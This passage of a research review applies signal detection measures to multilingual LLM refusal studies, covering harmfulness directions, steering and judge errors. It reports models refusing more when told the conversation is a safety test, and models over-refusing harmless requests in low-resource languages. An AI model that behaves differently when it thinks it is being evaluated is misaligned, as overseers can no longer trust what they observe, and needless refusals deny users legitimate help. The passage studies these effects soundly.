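| Gemma, English | 97.9% | 2.0% | 4.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 3.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama, English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 4.11 | 0.60 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Qwen, English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 3.91 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −0.10 | 1.66 |

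Gemma in Swahili is the only combination where both rates fell. The model still discriminates well in Swahili, and most of the change comes from a higher refusal threshold.

Llama in Swahili also has a high threshold. Its d' is half the English value, but the test is too easy and too small to show whether discrimination fell that far. If d' had stayed at 4.11 while the hit rate fell to 38.6%, Llama would have refused about five harmless requests in a million. The test has only 500 harmless requests, so the highest d' Llama could have scored at that hit rate, with the log-linear correction, is 2.8. It scored 2.1 because it refused four harmless requests, compared with two in English. A much higher threshold could therefore explain most of the drop in d'.

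Qwen, by contrast, refuses about 40% of all requests in Yoruba and about 5% in Amharic, and in each language it refuses harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate. Its d' is within sampling error of zero in both languages, although its thresholds differ by 1.4. Judged by hit rates alone, Qwen would seem much safer in Yoruba. Lowering its threshold in Amharic would make it behave as it does in Yoruba, refusing many more requests but distinguishing harmful from harmless ones no better.

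### Errors in the refusal labels

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its mistakes matter most where false refusals are rare. Human annotators checked 600 of its labels on answers in the low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. Most of the disagreements were cases where the judge labelled a non-refusal as a refusal, which it did for 32 of the 473 answers (6.8%) that the annotators counted as non-refusals.

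If the judge made this error equally often on harmful and harmless requests, a model that refused no harmless requests would appear to refuse 6.8% of them, a large part of the 9.8% average. Correcting both average rates for the judge's errors would raise the resulting d' from 1.1 to 1.7. The uncorrected high-resource averages give a d' of 3.5, so mislabelling probably explains some of the loss in discrimination but not most of it.

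The loss looks worse with a different judge. Aziz and colleagues relabelled the answers with Qwen3Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content. This raised Qwen's false-refusal rate in Burmese from 8.4% to 26.8% but its hit rate only from 29.5% to 31.8%, so its d' fell from 0.8 to 0.1. The choice of judge can also change results in high-resource languages. With a third judge, PolyGuard, Llama's hit rate in Japanese rises from 57% to 95%. Individual values in the tables are therefore uncertain, particularly in Burmese and Sinhala, where the annotators disagreed with the judge most often.

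### How the harmfulness score works

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which change from layer to layer. Aziz and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position of each request. They averaged these activations over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction pointing from typical harmless requests towards typical harmful ones. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

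Suppose each request had only two activations, averaging (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The harmful average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the harmless average scores −0.2. A request with activations of (2, 2) scores 2.8, which is slightly closer to the harmful average.

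For each model, Aziz and colleagues used the layer where the direction most influenced refusals, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They then scored requests in the other languages without recalculating the direction.

The score's AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst low-resource cases. Many combinations with a high AUC had low hit rates. So a harmful request usually scored higher than a harmless one in the same language, even when the model answered both.

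However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. This matters if a model has one refusal threshold for all languages. In the two-number example, if translation lowered every score by 3, the harmful average would drop to 1.8 and the harmless one to −3.2. The requests would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change, but a model that refused only requests scoring above 2.3 would now answer a typical harmful request.

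Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs. They added different amounts of the harmfulness direction while the models processed harmful requests. Refusals rose in the low-resource languages too, although they peaked at a larger amount there. This supports the idea that the models can use the direction to refuse, but the signal in these languages is too weak.

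### Why the AUC can stay high when d' collapses

A uniform downward shift in the scores would leave d' unchanged, but Qwen's d' drops from 3.5 to 0.6, so such a shift explains only part of the refusal data. Under the equal-variance model, a d' of 0.6 corresponds to an AUC of 0.66, well below the harmfulness score's AUC in most languages. Llama's average d' of 1.1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.79. Gemma's 2.0 corresponds to 0.92, so Gemma may have little or no gap between internal and behavioural discrimination.

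The gap may exist because refusals depend on more than the harmfulness score. An unfamiliar word, a topic or an odd phrase could make the model more likely to refuse one request and less likely to refuse the next, as if its threshold moved. This would make the measured d' too low, just as pooling data from people with different thresholds does. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* describes the same effect within a single person.

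If the threshold varies between requests with a standard deviation of 2, and the score itself has a standard deviation of 1, the measured d' is the true d' divided by √(1 + 2²), or 2.24. An internal d' of 1.5 would then be measured as 0.67 from the refusals. This variation also brings H and F closer together. Applied to Qwen's English rates, it would lower H from 89.5% to 71% and raise F from 0.4% to 12%. Together with a downward shift in the scores, the variation could produce the usual pattern in the low-resource languages, where H falls a lot and F rises a little.

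Another possibility is that the model doesn't use all the information that a classifier can find in its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a classifier that distinguishes true from false statements using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Disabling the internal features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the classifier. The steering results show that the harmfulness direction affects refusals, but some of the information behind its high AUC may not.

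The harm signal could also be lost before the model decides whether to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, when a model answered harmful requests, its activations at the last word of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests. A few positions later, at the end of the whole prompt, they resembled its activations for requests it was going to answer. A failure between those two positions would leave the earlier harm signal intact but still disrupt refusals.

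Some answers may also be neither refusals nor help. The judge is instructed to count a garbled or irrelevant answer as a non-refusal, which lowers both H and F. If half of Qwen's English answers were garbled at random, its d' would fall from 3.9 to about 2.8. But garbled answers can't explain why F rises. F might rise if a model apologises for not understanding a request, because the judge would probably count the apology as a refusal. This may partly explain Qwen's 39.8% in Yoruba.

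Small models often understand lower-resource languages poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could work out what a user was requesting. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters succeeded on 99.2% of requests in English but on only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Such models probably have some trouble judging harm in those languages too.

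### Weaker separation outside English

Wang and colleagues had explained the low refusal rates differently, arguing that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. As evidence, they calculated silhouette scores, which measure how much closer each request's activations are to those of its own kind than to those of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two kinds form tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap heavily.

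For Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. English also had the highest score in Qwen and Gemma, though only narrowly in Gemma. But the scores do not predict refusals well. Llama had a higher score in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues also note that they measured separation at the layer that triggers refusal, after the model has identified the harm.

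In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found a closer match between separation and refusals in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Compliance here is the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
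| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

This is better evidence that separation matters, because compliance rises almost steadily as separation falls. But it comes from one model, and Ivanova checked the translations into the three new languages using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not native fluency. The silhouette scores come from layer 30, whereas Ivanova found that the refusal signal matched the English one most closely around layers 35 to 40 in Bashkir and 20 to 25 in Tajik. Measuring at one layer can therefore make the separation look weaker than it is.

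Low silhouette scores are also compatible with a high AUC. The silhouette score depends on all of the thousands of activations, while the harmfulness score uses a single direction. Suppose there are 1,000 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful and harmless requests differ by 4 on one activation and not at all on the others. The silhouette score would be about 0.004, because the other 999 activations account for most of the distance between requests. The AUC along the one informative activation would be 0.998. So Aziz and colleagues can be right that a usable direction exists even if Wang and colleagues are right that the clusters overlap.

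### Harder harmless requests

A more serious objection is that nearly all the Alpaca requests are plainly harmless, so a classifier may be able to separate them from harmful requests by subject, length or phrasing. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with XSTest, in which the harmless requests share vocabulary with the harmful ones. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it unchanged to translations into nine languages. For comparison, they did the same with harmful requests from AdvBench, an earlier benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca. Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the AdvBench and Alpaca requests but 0.53 on XSTest.

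Balani and Panda used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Aziz and colleagues tested, so their results can be compared with that model's refusals. In the table, the fourth column gives the XSTest AUC converted to d' under the equal-variance model, and the last column gives d' calculated from the refusal rates Aziz and colleagues published.

| Language | AUC, Alpaca | AUC, XSTest | d' implied by XSTest | d' from refusals |
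|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

With Alpaca requests, the classifier works almost perfectly in every language, as Aziz and colleagues found. With XSTest, it still works well in French but is little better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results, with AUCs of 0.77 in Swahili and 0.55 in Amharic.

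The last two columns are surprisingly close, except for Chinese. They measure different things, because the refusals come from the easy Alpaca requests, and the match could be a coincidence. But it suggests an explanation that would fit both studies. Refusals may depend on a signal of actual harm that is weak in low-resource languages, while a classifier can do well on Alpaca by using differences in subject and style that don't affect whether the model refuses.

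Poor translation could also lower the XSTest scores. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how much of the original text survived. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation quality, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This check can miss translation errors because many of XSTest's harmless requests rely on English idioms. A word-for-word translation of "kill a Python process" may sound violent or meaningless in another language and still come back as the same English phrase. But such errors could also affect Arabic and Vietnamese, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

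The models also split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others. For each English word, Qwen uses about 8 tokens in Telugu and 1 in Chinese. Once Balani and Panda accounted for this splitting and for translation quality, the amount of text available in a language no longer had a statistically clear effect. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

A low AUC for a classifier trained on English does not prove that the information is missing, because the activations might separate harmful from harmless requests in Amharic along a different direction. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested a similar problem by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. The AUC of classifiers trained on broad data fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs, but training on matched examples recovered the distinction in the three models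 tested. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment in a low-resource language.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided some of the translation problems by having native speakers correct the requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless activations in each language and measured how much of the English difference it reproduced. Across three models and four languages, the share was below 10% except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. At least for these requests, this contradicts the idea that all languages share one strong harmfulness direction.

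Oppong and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results much as Aziz and colleagues do, as a failure to connect harmful content to the safety mechanism. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it clearly understood the language. But native speakers reported repetition, invented content and weak understanding in many other answers. Oppong and colleagues warn that Amharic text is split into so many pieces that the splitting alone may distort the measurements.

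For plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, the evidence supports Aziz and colleagues' claim that the models contain information about harmfulness that their refusals don't reflect. It doesn't show that the models can distinguish harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones, and the best available results suggest that in low-resource languages they often can't.

### Detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B

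*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides the clearest case of a model that detects harm in several languages but does not always act on it. The paper studies Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the main Indian languages, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The test set has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. This pairing makes the test harder than comparing harmful requests with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

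They calculated a harmfulness direction for each language and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In layer 11 of 19, the similarity was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. *LASA* (2026) similarly identifies a middle layer where requests are grouped by meaning more than by language.

Kompella and Mahajan then compared the activations when Sarvam-30B refused with those when it complied. The difference was largest in the last layers, and in every layer it was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10. A request's position along the harmfulness direction predicted refusal poorly. Even at the best layer, refused and answered requests were only 0.95 standard deviations apart (a d' of 0.95).

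The harmfulness direction can still cause refusals. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of the answer, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. When they added it during a single step, the effect faded within about two layers. They conclude that the model detects harm early and gradually turns that detection into a refusal as it writes.

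They say the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. That is slightly too strong, because the harmfulness signal was also stronger in English, where a classifier reading it was about seven percentage points more accurate. Sarvam's developers built the model for these languages, so its results are weak evidence about Qwen in Amharic. The account of refusal developing during the answer is based only on this model.

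### A classifier that corrects the refusals

Aziz and colleagues also tried to repair the refusals without retraining the models. They calculated a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and trained a simple classifier on each request's position along ten directions derived from them. They added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language and set the classifier's threshold on the combined data. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely. The method makes a refusal less likely for all other requests.

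The measure of success was selectivity, H − F, averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages. The method raised it from 34.0 points to 54.5. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same training data. CAST was no better on average than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of harmless requests.

Selectivity, like J in RefusalBench, can change with the threshold alone, so d' is a useful check. The values below come from the published rates, averaged over the six languages.

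| Model | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemma | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The repair lowered the threshold and also improved discrimination, with d' rising in all 18 combinations. Since the classifier reads only the model's own activations, this is further evidence that the activations contain information that the refusals did not reflect. But even after the repair, the average d' of 1.8 is only half the high-resource average of 3.6. False refusals of harmless requests also did not always decrease, and Qwen's rate in Yoruba rose from 39.8% to 48.6%.

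The test requests also came from the same source as the 64 examples, so the classifier could have learned features of PolyRefuse instead of harm in general. Aziz and colleagues tried the method on harmful requests from IndoSafety, a benchmark that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages. Qwen's hit rate rose from 6% to 68%. IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so these results don't measure how much over-refusal the method would cause on similar requests.

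Llama's average selectivity improved only when the classifier's training data included the 64 target-language examples, which raised it from 26.6 to 41.5. When the classifier learned only from high-resource languages, average selectivity rose to 38.6 for Qwen and 75.6 for Gemma, but fell to 19.0 for Llama. In Khmer, for example, Llama's hit rate dropped from 44.8% to 25.3%. This was probably because Llama's scores in low-resource languages were too low for a threshold set on high-resource languages, so the classifier labelled many harmful requests harmless and the method made Llama less likely to refuse them.

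The remaining errors have different causes in different models. Aziz and colleagues divided the harmful requests that each model still answered into those the classifier had missed and those it had caught without triggering a refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests still answered | Missed by the classifier | Caught but still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 52% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
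| Qwen | 37% | 32.2% | 67.8% |

A better classifier or a lower threshold could fix most of Gemma's errors, though a lower threshold would also increase its false refusals. Neither would help much with Qwen. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests and the method strengthened the signal for each of them, but Qwen still answered most of them.

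## Languages tested with harmful requests alone and with both kinds

Aziz and colleagues tested harmful and harmless requests in every language, so their data could show a fall in discrimination. Many multilingual safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied blank images) used such a benchmark to collect 1.9 million answers in ten languages. Its statistical model is far more detailed than d' and c, but without harmless requests it can't distinguish a changed threshold from poorer discrimination.

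### An item response model

The benchmark, MultiJail, has 315 prompts, each in English and nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small or fast versions. They ran most models at four temperature settings, which gave 61 configurations. They had GPT-5.2 score the answers, then reduced its scores to safe or unsafe.

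They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are models, the questions are prompts, and a safe answer counts as right. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%.

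| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability | How safe a model's answers are in English |
| δ | Language adjustment | How much safer or less safe that model is in another language |
| β | Prompt hardness | How hard it is to answer a prompt safely in English |
| γ | Language difficulty | How much harder a language makes every prompt, for every model |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap | How much harder one prompt is in one language than the other terms predict |
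| α | Prompt discrimination | How sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For example, the average configuration has an ability of 0.92, and the average α is 2.72. That configuration would answer a prompt with a hardness of 0 safely 92% of the time in English. The prompt-specific gap has a median size of 0.46. If the prompt is that much harder in Thai and nothing else changes, the safe-answer rate drops to 78%.

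The calculation needs some prompts that are about equally hard in every language. Otherwise, adding 1 to a language's difficulty and subtracting 1 from the gap of every prompt in that language would leave the predicted answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their gaps near zero.

Despite its name, α is unrelated to d', because it is a property of a prompt, not a model. If several models had the same d' but different thresholds, a prompt with moderate apparent harm could still get a high α, because the models with low thresholds would refuse it and the rest would answer it.

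### Models that fail most in English

Earlier studies mostly found that models are least safe in languages with little training text. But in 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. These 22 consisted of all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five from Anthropic. Configurations of the same model are not independent, but counting each model once gives a similar share (6 of 16). On a second benchmark, XSafety, the failure rate was also highest in English in 22 of 53 configurations, with fewer from Grok and some from OpenAI.

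Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it had failed to understand the Bengali. They used another model to look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, and found them in about 2% of those in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Removing these answers changed the rates of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. But the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would not reveal whether a model refuses Bengali requests more often whether or not they are harmful.

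Poor translation explains only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap. But this estimate comes from comparing prompts within each language, so it would miss a language whose translations were all equally weak. Native speakers also found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they rated. One Bengali translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. Only 43% of the answers to that prompt counted as safe, and its gap of 8.2 was among the largest in the study.

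Some of the prompts are not clearly harmful in English either. GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 (14.3%) to be harmless or mostly harmless from their wording. One asks how to stop criminals from using your credit card details online. DeepSeek's model failed on only about 3% of all prompts, so for most of these 45 it must have either refused or given an answer that the judge scored as safe. Refusing the credit card question is a mistake, but it does not raise the failure rate.

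### What the ability score leaves out

Under the equal-variance model, z(H) = d'/2 − c. Ability in the item response model corresponds to the whole expression d'/2 − c, so a language model can have high ability because it discriminates well (high d') or because its refusal threshold is low (low c).

If safe answers count as refusals, Grok's hit rates would be 78.0% in English and 87.7% in Bengali. If it refuses 5% of harmless requests in English, its d' in English is 2.4. Whether the higher Bengali hit rate reflects better discrimination, a lower refusal threshold or both then depends entirely on the false-refusal rate in Bengali.

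| F in Bengali | d' in Bengali | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | Better discrimination than in English, and a lower threshold |
| 10% | 2.4 | Only the threshold is lower |
| 20% | 2.0 | Worse discrimination, hidden by a much lower threshold |

Answers to harmless prompts would help to choose between these rows, but more answers to harmful prompts would not. Item response theory could handle both kinds of prompt by giving each model two scores in each language, one for how readily it refuses any request and one for how much more readily it refuses harmful requests than harmless ones.

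The same gap affects another of the study's findings. A single ability score accounts for most of the differences between models across MultiJail's 18 types of harm. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. That may be true, but models that differed only in their refusal thresholds would produce the same result.

### A note that announces a safety test

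Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company adapted for Indian languages. They mainly asked whether models refuse more often when the request follows a note that the conversation is a safety test.

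Averaged over models and languages, the note raised the hit rate by 13.8 points and the false-refusal rate by 3.9. Garg and colleagues conclude that the note "acts mainly on harmful prompts", but the false-refusal rates start near zero, where threshold shifts are hard to see. The table shows d' and c, calculated from the published rates for each model with the log-linear correction and then averaged. Each cell gives the value without the note and then with it.

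| Language | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.8% → 88.3% | 1.6% → 2.8% | 2.86 → 3.10 | 0.66 → 0.36 |
| Hindi | 78.9% → 90.1% | 4.3% → 8.4% | 2.52 → 2.65 | 0.46 → 0.04 |
| Bengali | 76.3% → 92.0% | 5.9% → 11.0% | 2.28 → 2.63 | 0.43 → −0.09 |
| Tamil | 70.0% → 85.8% | 5.6% → 10.0% | 2.12 → 2.37 | 0.53 → 0.11 |
| Telugu | 74.9% → 88.2% | 9.0% → 10.9% | 2.12 → 2.47 | 0.34 → 0.04 |
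| Kannada | 75.1% → 91.2% | 9.7% → 16.5% | 2.06 → 2.41 | 0.28 → −0.21 |

The threshold fell in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 0.41. For comparison, the difference between Gupta and Tanwisuth's Answer and Refuse prompts was 0.25. A large part of the effect is therefore a threshold shift.

The change in threshold doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because d' also rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, by 0.28 on average. If the threshold alone had raised the hit rate by 13.8 points, the false-refusal rate would have risen by nine or ten points instead of 3.9. Unequal variance is unlikely to explain the difference, since apparent harm would have to vary about twice as much among the harmless requests as among the harmful ones.

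A simpler explanation doesn't involve better discrimination. The judge was told to label an answer a refusal if it gave no substantive help. Some harmless requests may get such answers for reasons unrelated to harm, for instance because the model can't follow the question, and a note about safety would not change those. Suppose these answers make up 5 percentage points of the 6.9% false-refusal rate in the Indian languages, and are equally common for harmful requests. Lowering the threshold by just under 0.6 would then be enough on its own to produce almost exactly the observed rise in both rates. Garg and colleagues have released all 47,880 labelled answers, so this could be checked by reading the refusals of harmless requests.

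Besides announcing a test, the note warns that unsafe answers count as safety failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse. A fairer test of whether models react to evaluation itself compares two milder notes. Both say that the answers are logged, but one gives product improvement as the reason and the other says that a safety team will review the logs. The hit rate was 4.6 points higher with the safety-team note, and the false-refusal rate was about 1.4 points higher.

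### Similar hit rates, different discrimination

Without the note, the four models refused 77.8% of harmful requests in English and 75.0% in the Indian languages. But their false-refusal rate was 1.6% in English and 6.9% in the Indian languages, so their average d' was lower in the Indian languages (2.2, compared with 2.9 in English). The refusal rates for harmful requests were similar mainly because the models' thresholds were lower in the Indian languages (0.4 on average, compared with 0.7 in English).

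With the note, the Indian languages had a slightly higher hit rate than English (89.4% against 88.3%), but their false-refusal rate was about four times as high (11.3% against 2.8%).

Gemma 3 refused 71.9% of harmful requests in English and a higher share in all five Indian languages, reaching 93.0% in Kannada. But it also refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada, compared with 1.0% in English. Its discrimination ability (d') was slightly lower in Kannada than in English (2.5 against 2.8), while its refusal threshold dropped from 0.8 to −0.2. The extra refusals in Kannada therefore come from a lower threshold rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

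Claude Opus translated the harmful requests, while the harmless ones came from an existing dataset that used a different translation system. A difference in quality between the two systems could affect these comparisons by raising or lowering one of the two rates without changing the other.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Some of the refusals that Garg and colleagues recorded may really be failures to understand, and this problem isn't limited to their study. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate label, deflection, for answers that neither refuse nor do what the user asked. These answers are usually off-target or suggest that the model didn't understand. Eight models were given 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, in English and six African languages. The requests are hard because they resemble the benchmark's harmful ones.

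| Language | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 48% | 13% |
| Average of six African languages | 33% | 40% | 28% |
| Swahili | 38% | 45% | 18% |
| Amharic | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Yoruba | 29% | 33% | 38% |

The models answered fewer harmless requests in the African languages than in English, even though they also refused fewer, because deflections more than doubled. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the harmless requests in English and 17% in Igbo, but its deflections rose from 12% to 46%, and the share it answered fell from 47% to 37%. Its false-refusal rate falls by 24 points from English to Igbo if deflections count as non-refusals, but rises by 10 points if they count as refusals.

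These results also bear on Grok's English reversal. If Grok had a lower refusal threshold outside English, it should refuse more harmless requests there. Grok 3 refused 32% of harmless requests in English and 33% in Swahili, and Grok 4.3 refused 52% in English and 46% in Swahili. This is some evidence against a lower threshold in Swahili, though Zhang and colleagues tested other versions of Grok.

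The reported refusal rates are surprisingly high, with GPT-5.2 refusing 72% of the harmless requests in English. Some of these refusals could be labelling errors, because the judge's labels were designed for answers to harmful requests, and Akinode and colleagues report a human check only for those answers.

### How the coding changes d'

Dahir (2026) published enough data in *SomaliBench Eval* to compare the ways of counting such answers. The study gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in Somali and later added 50 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer to a harmful request as refused, complied or unclear, where unclear meant in the wrong language, incoherent or off topic. Depending on the model, 30% to 91% of answers to the harmful Somali requests were unclear, compared with none for the English requests.

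The table below shows results for two of the models. An answer to a harmless request counts as unclear if it neither refused nor helped.

| Model | Unclear answers count as | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Non-refusals | 60% | 4% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Missing data | 86% | 11% | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Refusals | 90% | 68% | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Non-refusals | 25% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
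| Qwen2.5 7B | Missing data | 86% | 100% | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusals | 96% | 100% | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The same answers can make Gemma appear either reluctant or very quick to refuse, depending on how they are coded. Qwen's results are even less stable. Leaving out its unclear answers gives it the same hit rate as Gemma, but leaves only six answers to harmless requests, all refusals. Qwen did not give a helpful answer to any of the 50 harmless requests. Its d' in Somali is therefore weak evidence of how it judges harm, whichever coding is used.

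Research on languages has used all three codings. Aziz and colleagues' judge counted garbled answers as non-refusals. Zhang and colleagues treated invalid answers as missing data, though these were only 0.7% of the total. Garg and colleagues left out unusable answers but counted answers with no substantive help as refusals.

The answers to both kinds of request also need the same labeller. Another of Dahir's models, Aya 23 8B, refused 5% of the harmful requests and 34% of the harmless ones, which gives a d' of −1.2. Aya is unlikely to detect harm and then refuse less because of it, so the negative value may come from the labelling. Claude labelled nearly all the answers to harmful requests, while Dahir labelled the answers to harmless ones by hand, using different questions. An apology for not understanding Somali might be labelled unclear under one scheme and an over-refusal under the other.

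### Low harm without refusal

Some studies measure only how many answers are harmful and don't count refusals. This makes the problem worse, because every useless answer then counts as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports an audit of answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful. The models had fetched a web page for a harmful request and had instructions to answer in the page's language.

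For the four smallest models, only 17.9% of the non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili were refusals. Another 79.2% cited the language as a problem or were unusable. This share falls to 62.5% if vague answers, which may be deliberate, don't count as failures. In Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% of the same models' non-harmful answers were refusals. The larger open models and the commercial models did much better, with refusals making up 70% to 91% of their non-harmful answers in every language. An AI judge labelled the answers for this audit, and no human checked the labels.

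About 35% of the small models' answers in Igbo and Swahili were non-harmful. Counting all of these as refusals would make the hit rate 35%, but counting only real refusals would make it about 6%.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by recording what a model does instead of interpreting its answer. The same study recorded whether models fetched the page for harmful requests and for harmless requests to summarise the same page. If not fetching counts as a refusal, the published rates give these values.

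| Models | Language | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four smallest | English | 38.3% | 2.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Four smallest | Igbo | 7.8% | 6.3% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Four commercial | English | 60.9% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Four commercial | Igbo | 26.7% | 4.7% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The small models almost completely lost the ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. This fits their poor results on the study's comprehension test.

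The commercial models' results are harder to interpret because their d' fell by almost half while their false-refusal rate barely changed. A few failures to fetch a page for a harmless request could have nothing to do with harm, since a malformed attempt also counts as not fetching. If such failures made up most of the 4.5% false-refusal rate in English, a higher threshold could explain most of the drop in the hit rate without lowering the false-refusal rate much. These models understood 74% of the Igbo requests, so poor comprehension can't account for the whole drop.

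### Judges that make more mistakes in some languages

A judge's errors can make a model's discrimination look worse than it is. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-refusal rate of 10% has a d' of 2.56. If the judge mislabels a random tenth of the answers, the measured rates become 82% and 18%, and d' falls to 1.8. If it mislabels a fifth, d' falls to 1.3. So if the judge makes more mistakes in one language, the model will seem worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that language.

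Judges' agreement with human labels varies between languages. Akinode and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels for answers to harmful requests with the majority view of three native speakers. The labels matched the majority view for 80% of the answers in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Many of the mismatches could be between deflection and compliance, which would not affect d' if both count as non-refusals, so these figures are not directly comparable with the error rates in the example above.

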